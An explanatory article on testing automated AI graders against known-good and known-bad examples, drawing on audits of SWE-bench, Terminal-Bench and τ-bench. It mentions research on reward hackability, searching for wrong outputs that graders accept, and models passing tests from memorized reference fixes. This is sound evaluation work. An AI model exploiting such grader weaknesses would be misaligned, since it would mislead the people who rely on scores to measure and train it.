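# Checking automated graders against known-good and known-bad examples before use

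## What an automated grader is and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated grader is software that accepts, rejects or scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. Developers depend on graders because models produce far more answers, programs and conversations than people could mark by hand. But graders, which are often AI models themselves, also make mistakes. One way to find these mistakes before anyone relies on a grader is to run it on outputs whose correct verdict is already known.

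### Kinds of grader and their uses

A *test suite* grades programs by running them. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, the model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and tests then run on the patched project. In one task, from the web framework Django, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only one password, "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that skip the conversion and still pass.

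An *answer matcher* pulls the final answer out of a response and compares it with the reference solution, the answer that came with the task. A matcher that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error.

A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to grade, often against a written rubric. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from January 2026, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose rubric includes showing empathy for a frustrated customer, which string comparison can't check.

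Developers train a *reward model* on preference or quality labels, and it returns a number as a score. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same equation, it should score the correct one higher. With a cut-off on the score, it accepts and rejects like any other grader. A *safety classifier* sorts prompts or replies into harmless and harmful. It should let through "How do I kill a Python process?" and block a request for instructions on synthesizing a nerve agent.

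A grader's verdicts can be used in several ways. The share of outputs it accepts can serve as a benchmark *score*. In reinforcement learning, the verdict on each attempt is the *reward*, and the policy (the model being trained) shifts towards whatever earns it. Verdicts can also serve as a *filter* that determines which examples stay in a training set or which replies reach a user. Some AI systems now rewrite their own code or tooling in rounds, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that a grader's verdicts select the next version.

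One program often does more than one of these jobs. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, observes that the matchers that supply rewards when models are trained on mathematics also produce the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks. A single bug can therefore distort both a model's training and the later measurement of its accuracy.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a bad output and a *false rejection* when it rejects a good one. For example, a safety classifier makes a false acceptance when it allows a harmful request and a false rejection when it blocks a harmless one. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, describes how a lenient grader rewards incomplete patches and a strict one penalises correct patches that differ from the reference fix.

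Two rates describe how accurate a grader is. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Neither is enough alone, since a grader that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

These terms fit every kind of grader only if "good" is always the positive class, and not every paper follows that convention. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language-model judges on spotting human-rights violations, a "false negative" is a violation that the judge missed, which is a false acceptance. Elsewhere a false negative is usually the opposite error, a correct answer marked wrong, so it helps to check which class a paper treats as positive before comparing figures.

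A grader can also fail to return any verdict. Xin tested one matcher that crashed or timed out on 12.7% of correct answers in altered notation and accepted all the others. The matcher's problem was in reading the answers, which aplain error rate would not have shown. Worse, if a grader crashes on every wrong answer of some type and the tester counts only acceptances, the grader appears to have no false acceptances of that type.

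### Inconsistent graders, wrong graders and badly stated tasks

Some graders give different verdicts on the same output. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers fifty times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality and both models are old, so this is something of a stress test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same verdict in all eight repeats on 705 of 774 agent runs (91.1%).

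Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote reduces this kind of noise but doesn't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe the extreme case of a judge that always prefers whichever response comes first. Its test-retest reliability (its agreement with itself on repeated trials) would be perfect, but its verdicts would have nothing to do with quality. Two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position.

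Xin found a clearer case in a matcher that tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000. It always rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 and always accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Its false acceptance rate across all off-by-one answers was 16.0%, which doesn't show where the threshold is.

Sometimes the grader works as its designer intended and the task is at fault. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate *outcome validity*, which holds when a positive verdict indicates success at the task, from *task validity*, which holds when an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability under test. Anthropic's guide gives an example of each failing. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, a grader rejected "96.12" because the key held "96.124991…", which is a failure of outcome validity. On Terminal-Bench, a set of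 command-line tasks, a task could require a script without saying where to save it while the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could follow all the instructions and still fail.

A badly designed task can also be too easy to pass. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

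The distinction matters for the repair because better comparison code will not help if two competent readers disagree about what the task requires. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that OpenAI was worried enough about such mismatches to have experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at least six times.

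### How grader errors change a score

Suppose a model produces good outputs at a true rate *t*. The grader accepts a share of the good ones equal to its sensitivity. It also accepts some of the bad ones, a share equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two gives the observed pass rate:

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets out this relation for language-model judges, building on work that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The relation holds for any grader that accepts or rejects. The following example uses a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and 100 outputs from each model.

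| True pass rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to accept | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 40% | 36 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 48% |
| 60% | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% |
| 80% | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% |
| 100% | 90 of 100 | none to accept | 90% |

The models with true rates of 40% and 60% are 20 points apart, but their scores are only 14 points apart. Rearranging the formula shows why:

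observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *t*

This is a straight line in *t* with slope sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7. The measured difference between two models is the true difference times that slope, so a 20-point difference shows up as 14 points. Detecting a 14-point difference takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a 20-point one. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can also use the line to solve for the true rate.

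The slope is called *Youden's index*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training rewards and uses an equivalent form, the rate at which the grader accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. A perfect grader has an index of 1. At 0, the grader accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so its scores carry no information about quality. Below 0, better models get lower scores.

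Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the model's true rate as well as the grader. Lee and colleagues show that the grader's errors cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates. In the example, that is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. The grader overstates the rate of any model below two thirds and understates the rate of any model above it.

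Youden's index combines two error rates into one number, so quite different graders can get similar scores. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a language-model grader falsely accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and falsely rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives an index of about 0.50. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, measured on other sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones, for an index of about 0.59. The small difference between the indices does not show that the reward model is much better for keeping bad examples out of a training set. The index also leaves out which outputs cause the errors, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gives this as a reason it predicts the course of training poorly.

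### When the ranking reverses

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and the index is positive, it ranks the models in the right order on average. If these rates differ between models, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose model A has a true rate of 60% and model B 50%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. B's wrong answers are more plausible, so the grader's specificity is 0.8 on A's outputs but only 0.6 on B's. Out of 100 outputs from each model, the grader passes 62 of A's (54 correct and 8 wrong) and 65 of B's (45 correct and 20 wrong), so the worse model scores higher.

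*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a general way to account for grading errors when comparing two models. A model's net error is the percentage of its outputs that are bad but accepted, minus the percentage that are good but rejected. The measured difference between two models is off by exactly the difference between their net errors. The net error is 8 − 6 = 2 points for A and 20 − 5 = 15 points for B, so A's true lead of 10 points is measured as 10 + 2 − 15 = −3.

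Crayton applies the same arithmetic to comparisons between prompts. A grader that looked for unsupported claims did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined accuracy measure) of 0.916 out of 1. But on 300 matched cases, the grader's labels showed a rate of such claims 9.3 points higher with one style of prompt than with a neutral prompt. The reference labels, which came from another language model, showed a difference of 2.3 points.

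Grader errors can also put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues had language-model judges estimate how often each of six chatbots wins on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data. Rankings based on Gemini-3-Flash's raw verdicts never matched the full order from the human votes, while those based on GPT-4.1's matched it in 86% of the splits.

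When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, give a reason to doubt that the weak tests had put the wrong agent on top. Looking at 30 top agents, they found that the stronger tests reject between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that had passed the original tests, depending on the agent. This spread is wider than chance would produce, so the error rates do differ between agents. But the correction reversed 8 of 18 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of close neighbours was already mostly noise. The stronger tests did shrink the group of agents at the top that are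 statistically indistinguishable from the leader, from 23 to five.

### Exemplars and the four checks

This arithmetic requires the grader's two error rates. We estimate them using *exemplars*, which are outputs whose correct verdict is already known. Known-good exemplars test the grader's sensitivity, and known-bad ones test its specificity.

We can sometimes tell whether an example is right or wrong from how it was made. Xin adds a full stop to a reference answer, which leaves it right, or changes its number by one, which makes it wrong. But the way an example was made doesn't always guarantee its label. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues use the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. Removing a line doesn't always break a patch, so they check by hand every case where the grader's verdict contradicts the intended one.

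Four checks use known-good or known-bad examples in different ways. *Running the reference solution* means giving the grader the answer that came with the task, which it must accept. This check usually also includes an empty attempt, which the grader must reject.

*Planting faults*, or mutation testing, means copying a correct answer and putting one deliberate fault in each copy. The copies are called *mutants*, and a grader's *mutation score* is the share of valid mutants it rejects. Software engineers use the method to measure how good a program's tests are. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) applies it to graders, with a correct run of the task in place of the program and the grader in place of the tests.

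When *searching for wrong answers that pass*, a person or a model looks for *exploits*, which are wrong outputs that the grader accepts. In the fourth check, *comparing verdicts with held-out human labels*, people grade a sample of outputs that nobody used to build or tune the grader, and the tester counts how many of the grader's verdicts differ from theirs.

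## Requiring the reference solution to pass and an empty one to fail

The reference solution is the easiest known-good example to obtain, and an attempt that does nothing is the easiest known-bad one. Checking a grader against both takes two runs per task and no human labels, so benchmark builders can do it for thousands of tasks before release.

### How SWE-bench filters its tasks

SWE-bench, from which OpenAI later selected SWE-bench Verified, draws on GitHub, where developers report problems as *issues* and propose changes as *pull requests*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept 11,407 that the projects had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They split each of these in two: the changes to test files became the grader, and the rest became the gold patch. A script then took each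 task through six steps:

1. Restore the project to its state just before the pull request.
2. Install it.
3. Add the new tests.
4. Run the tests and save the results.
5. Apply the gold patch.
6. Run the same tests again and save the results.

If any step failed, the script dropped the task, which removed roughly half of the candidates. Comparing the two sets of results then identifies two kinds of test. A *fail-to-pass* test fails at step 4 and passes at step 6. For example, in one task from the algebra package SymPy, the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the new test checks that it returns the right expression. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times and guards against a fix that breaks something else. A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test to stay in the benchmark, and 2,294 tasks remained. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

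A model's patch has to pass every test of both kinds. Step 4 therefore also tests an empty attempt, because a model that changes nothing leaves the project in the same state as in that step, where at least one test fails.

The gold patch can't fail this grader on the day the grader is built, because both lists contain only tests that the gold patch passed. The grading excludes tests that the patch broke and tests that failed both before and after it was applied. Rerunning the gold patch later is a good check of the installation, but gives little evidence of whether the tests were right.

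### Terminal-Bench's oracle and do-nothing runs

A Terminal-Bench task includes an instruction, a container (an isolated system with the necessary files and software), a set of tests, and a reference script called the *oracle*. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for task writers, describes two automatic checks. The Oracle check runs the reference script and then the tests, which must pass. The NOP check (for "no operation") runs the tests on an untouched container, where they must fail. If the tests fail after the oracle runs, the task may be impossible, and if they pass on the untouched container, every model may get full marks.

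*TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,530 terminal tasks, requires every test to fail on the do-nothing run, whereas SWE-bench requires only one to fail. The stricter rule catches individual tests that pass whatever the agent does, but it also rules out regression tests, which should pass both before and after the solution is applied. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) also requires the grader to reject an agent that states the required outputs without making the required changes.

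### An agent that does nothing and passes

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Running the empty attempt before release would have revealed this.

Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. Its grader can compare the final database with the one the reference solution produces. On 24 of the 146 airline and banking tasks they tested, the reference solution does not change the database, as happens when the right response is to refuse a request, so an agent that does nothing leaves the same database. The grader can also check the agent's messages for required information, but 23 of the 24 tasks list none, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on them.

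Changing the database comparison can't fix these tasks, because the good attempt and the bad one leave identical databases. The grader has to check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the fare rules and explained them to the customer.

### What the two runs catch

There are four possible combinations of results.

| Reference | Empty attempt | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | no fault found |
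| passes | passes | tests that never run or check nothing; a task where idleness and success look the same |
| fails | fails | broken environment; wrong reference; tests that no answer can satisfy |
| fails | passes | swapped verdicts; a reference that breaks something that worked before |

When the reference solution fails, someone has to find the cause. A missing dependency may be stopping the tests from working, or the reference script may be wrong, which Abundant AI calls the hardest case to fix. The grading code can also be wrong. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks from the agent benchmark GAIA2 where the grader rejected correct references because it called an auxiliary service under the wrong condition.

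Sometimes a reference solution fails because of the user's own setup. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict, and one task's environment would not build. They attributed all 33 problems to their setup and excluded those tasks. Without this check, they would have used a grader that did not work on half of the tasks.

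Many tasks also fail validation when software builds them. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that 15,389 of 36,846 automatically constructed tasks (41.8%) passed validation. In 8,859 of the rejected tasks, the tests or the solution had failed.

Running the reference solution and the empty attempt only once each can miss *flaky* tests, whose results change from run to run on the same code. Zhang and colleagues ran their candidate patches three times on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gold patch passed every time on all 140, but on two SymPy tasks the verdict on a bad patch changed between runs. The empty attempt therefore needs to be repeated as many times as the reference solution. Even three runs can miss a flaky test. A test that fails correct code 10% of the time will pass all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and it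 takes 20 runs to bring that down to 12%.

### Tests written by language models

The reference run is especially useful when a language model writes the tests, because nobody has relied on those tests yet. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many such tests the reference run removes. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write additional tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests looked too weak. Each new test was supposed to fail on a particular patch that the existing tests had accepted. A script added the new test to the project, applied the gold patch and ran the test.

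Of 111 new tests, 40 passed on the gold patch, 65 failed, three crashed and three did not run. Of the 105 that clearly passed or failed, 61.9% were defective. Rajan also examined six failing tests from an earlier run that had no gold-patch check. A language-model judge had approved all six, but Rajan found a concrete bug in each. One test required Django's escape() function to decode HTML entities, although the function is meant to encode them. Another passed the same argument twice, which Python does not allow. No correct patch could pass a grader that included a test like that.

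The 61.9% comes from one model and 11 tasks, so it is a rough guide at best. Some of the failures may also be due to the assignment, because in three of the 11 tasks the "wrong" patches that had passed turned out to be identical to the gold patch, and no test can pass on the gold patch and fail on a copy of it.

Passing on the gold patch isn't enough for a new test either. In three runs that used the gold-patch check, the judge rated many tests effective against their target patches, and Rajan could settle 42 of these verdicts by running the tests. In 16 of the 42, the test passed on both the gold patch and the wrong patch it was meant to block. For a test meant to close a known gap, the wrong patch is a much better known-bad example than an empty one.

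### Why an error or a skip must count as a failure

Rajan's script discarded tests that failed on the gold patch but kept those that crashed or did not run. In the same three runs, execution could not settle 26 of the judge's approvals, and 18 of those were for tests that had crashed or been skipped at the gold-patch check. Rajan concludes that an errored or skipped check should count as a failure. The check is meant to show that the grader accepts a correct answer, and a crash does not show that. A tester who leaves such cases out of the count will report a clean result for tasks where the grader has never worked.

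When an empty attempt crashes the tests, the result can look like a correct rejection. Suppose the gold patch adds a function and the tests import it by name. Without the patch, the import fails, the tests crash and the empty attempt scores zero, as it should. But the tests might check only that the function exists, and they will also crash if a model solves the problem using a different name. Jimenez and colleagues therefore removed every task whose first test run contained an import error or a missing attribute. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a pipeline for building such benchmarks, calls tasks whose tests could not run before the patch "error2pass" and excludes them because they can make models look worse than they are.

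Not every crash on the empty attempt is a defect, though. In the kernS task, the crash is the bug the model has to fix. So someone has to check why the empty attempt failed, or at least have a script sort the error messages.

Partly applied patches cause a similar problem. One of Rajan's scripts applied whichever pieces of a patch fitted, silently dropped the others and ran the tests. None of the 25 patches it was meant to verify applied cleanly, so the script could return verdicts on incomplete versions of them. Rajan replaced it with a step that stops with an error unless the whole patch applies.

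### From two correct verdicts to a sound grader

It is tempting to conclude that a grader is sound once the reference passes and the empty answer fails. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. The reference is correct.
2. A grader that accepts the reference will accept other correct answers.
3. The empty answer is wrong.
4. A grader that rejects the empty answer will reject other wrong answers.
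5. The grader will behave the same way when models are tested as it did during the check.

A grader's usefulness depends mostly on how it grades other answers, and the two runs provide almost no evidence about that. A grader that accepts any non-empty answer and one that accepts only an exact copy of the reference would both give the right verdict on both runs, on every task. Yet the first has a specificity close to 0, and the second has a sensitivity close to 0. Youden's index is about 0 for both, so neither grader's scores would provide useful information about a model.

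The two runs test the grader on only one correct answer and one incorrect answer. The reference solution is the one correct answer that the task's author certainly had in mind, and an empty attempt is about as far from correct as an answer can be. Models mostly produce answers somewhere between these two.

τ²-bench offers a measurement of how much can go wrong there. Besides the 24 tasks on which an idle agent passes the database comparison, Zhang and colleagues found 33 whose grader rejects the idle agent but accepts at least one near-miss, meaning the reference with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On those tasks the grader caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. Correct answers fare no better on some benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that reviewers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions,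 and every one of those tasks had already been through the gold-patch filter. (OpenAI counted a task if any one of three reviewers flagged it, so the figure is on the high side.)

The idle agent on the airline tasks shows that the check can't always assume the grader will detect that an empty answer is wrong. This premise is the easiest to deal with, because the check itself exposes the problem when the empty answer passes.

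Zhang and colleagues describe passing their longer series of checks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a verdict, and this applies even more strongly to these two runs. Something is definitely broken if the reference solution fails, but a pass rules out only the faults that would have affected that one answer.

### Wrong, stale and missing references

A wrong reference often passes, because the grader and the reference usually come from the same source. An answer matcher almost always accepts a wrong reference, because it compares the stored answer with itself. Some agent benchmarks have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The grader studied in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* works out the expected final state by replaying the reference solution, so a mistaken reference produces a mistaken target and then matches it.

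Buchanan and colleagues tested an audit process that combines reference runs with review by language models. They applied it to 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. It flagged 14 tasks, and manual review confirmed that 12 of them were defective. But human reviewers also found an incorrect reference answer that the process had missed, in a task from the biology benchmark Lab-Bench.

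A reference can also be good code that doesn't match the task. Rajan reports 15 agent-written patches that behaved differently from the gold fix and followed the written issue more closely than it did. To catch this, someone has to compare the reference with the instructions, ideally without looking at the tests.

Reference solutions can also stop working over time. The original Terminal-Bench had a task that involved downloading a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Rerunning the reference is a good way to detect this drift, and better than asking a model to read the task. When Buchanan and colleagues had inexpensive language models classify defects, the models agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted, so the team relied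 on reference runs. Their system can run the check automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a task. Because tasks can drift without anyone editing them, it makes sense to run the references on a schedule too, and again before any important evaluation.

Some tasks have no reference solution. Harbor, a software package for running agents on such tasks, treats the solution file as optional, but according to its documentation, the oracle run can't serve as a sanity check without one. A tester can still check that an empty attempt fails. When Zhang and colleagues had agents write new graders without seeing any reference, they tested each terminal-task grader in the task's own environment. If the grader crashed or accepted a result known to be wrong, such as the task's untouched starting state, the agent got one chance to fix it. However, they found that when ordinary coding agents did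 deliver a working grader, its mistakes were mainly rejections of correct solutions, which an empty attempt can't reveal. To catch those, the tester needs at least one known-good answer, either written by a person or produced by a model and confirmed by a person.

### What Terminal-Bench 2.1 had to repair

The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with reference solutions and had been through human review, model-assisted audits and attempts to cheat the tests. Users still filed more than 50 reports of defects within months. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

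Buchanan and colleagues sort the defects into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks the instructions didn't match the tests, 12 had drifted, and eight had problems with the environment or with limits on time, memory or processors. The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) reported only nine cases of drift. The repairs changed the reference solution in eight of the 28 tasks. In the other 20, the team changed only the instructions, tests, environment or limits.

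Disagreements between instructions and tests did the most damage. In a task called query-optimize, the tests required the agent to leave the database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. A reference solution can easily meet a hidden requirement like this because its author, unlike the agents, can see the tests. On five tasks, the average pass rate across agents rose from 15% or less to more than 50% after the repair; one of them, a puzzle about writing a single file that works in both C and Python, went from 5% to 80%. Agents had often been producing valid solutions that the tests rejected. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* advises authors to run the reference solution and also read failed agent runs, which is probably the only way to find such faults.

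Task authors had set resource limits based on their own usage, and some were so tight that the reference solution or the tests reached the limit on memory or disk. A reference that barely fits may pass on the author's machine and fail on someone else's. The team raised the limits that were too tight, aiming for at least 1.5 times the observed usage of the reference and the tests.

Across 19 agents, scores moved by as much as 12 percentage points and leaderboard positions by up to three places, though the overall order changed little. Not every score went up. In a typesetting task called overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the grader with no correct result to compare against, and it had been accepting wrong outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

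## Correct answers that differ from the reference

Many of the faulty tests in Terminal-Bench rejected valid solutions because they enforced requirements that weren't in the instructions. A grader with this fault is *over-strict*. It checks how closely an answer resembles the reference solution instead of whether the answer meets the stated requirements.

Running the reference solution can't reveal whether a grader rejects other correct solutions. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a fix to a Django date widget that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". The reference patch returns that string, so it passes. Another developer might return the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates. The test would reject that fix even though it also stops the crash.

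Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give this example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* and propose a useful definition. Tests are over-strict if a competent developer who knows the project and has read the task, but has seen neither the tests nor the original fix, could reasonably write a correct fix that fails them.

It is harder to prove that a test is too strict than that it is too lenient. A single wrong patch that passes shows that the test is too lenient. When a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong, and running the test again won't show which. Someone has to compare the patch with the task description, which is often informal.

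### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged.

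The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too *narrow* because they enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests were too *wide* because they checked functionality that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, to read type hints, so that an argument declared as a string appears as a string in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but that name isn't in the issue. If a model writes the same logic under another name, the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagram. SWE-bench's original filter was meant to remove tasks whose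 tests crash in this way before the fix, but this one remained.

The tests for the SymPy task cover more than the task description. The description reports a bug in the function nthroot_mod, which solves xⁿ = a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this bug also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

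OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, and over-strict tests are one reason a model struggles, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The audit did not examine the other 362 tasks.

Some of those 362 probably have over-strict tests too, because a model can pass such a test by happening to make the same choice as the reference. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks, and flagged a task if both models concluded that its tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of 206 tasks with known labels, the two models had caught 89% of the over-strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates barely changes the 23% estimate, but the labelled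 tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the tests are at fault. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% passed. In one Django task, 22 of 23 rejected patches passed once the test checked the rendered web page instead of a stored value. One of them had stored the string "255" where the original test required the integer 255, but the rendered page was the same.

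Loosening a test lets more patches pass, even if the test wasn't too strict. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. On four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete in the same way, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct.

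### Passing from memory

Some models pass over-strict tests because they were trained on the reference solution. SWE-bench's projects are public, so their fixes, tests and release notes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and the model implemented it.

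In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such memories are. They showed models a task's number and parts of the issue, but no code, and human experts judged whether the replies contained details that the prompt had not revealed. Each model tested recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

They also disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguises did not lower pass rates on tasks created after the models' release, which suggests the models had been relying on familiarity with the older projects. We can't tell from this how many over-strict tests the models passed from memory, but it makes the Django case seem less unusual.

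Memorization can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each write a working fix for 80 of 100 tasks, but on 20 of those 80 the tests require a name that the task doesn't mention. If only the first model has memorized the names, it passes 80 tasks and the second passes about 60. The grader's sensitivity is then 1.0 for the first model and about 0.75 for the second, even though both fixed the same number of bugs.

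A task isn't necessarily fair just because a model has passed it. A pass is better evidence of fairness if the task is newer than the model's training data.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks that also come from the history of real projects. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited that benchmark too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026.

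An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and some attempts by models, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its code and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The reviews found four main kinds of defect:

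- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the prompt leaves open.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI had previously called the second kind "wide tests". The new name describes the same mismatch as a fault in the prompt. One can fix it by adding the requirement to the prompt or removing it from the tests. Unlike the other kinds, low-coverage tests cause false acceptances. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

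OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review looked at tasks that the first filter had passed. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the public tasks for over-strict tests alone, but Aggarwal and Hu had no known-sound SWE-Bench Pro tasks to test the judges on, so the number of false alarms among those flags is unknown.

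OpenAI's explanation for the strict tests applies to any benchmark built from pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, and have no reason to make them accept every other correct solution.

### Finding other correct answers

A tester can check directly for over-strictness by giving the grader several correct answers that differ from the reference. Some of these can be made by rewriting the reference without changing its meaning. In the pylint task, for example, a tester could rename get_annotation everywhere it appears in the gold patch. The program would behave as before, but the tests would fail, which would reveal the hidden requirement. This kind of rewrite is easy to automate, and nobody has to judge whether the new patch is correct.

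Rewriting the gold patch would not reveal the problem in the SymPy task, because any faithful rewrite also fixes the two issues that the description leaves out and so passes the tests. To find tests that check behavior missing from the description, the tester needs a solution from a person or model that has seen only the description.

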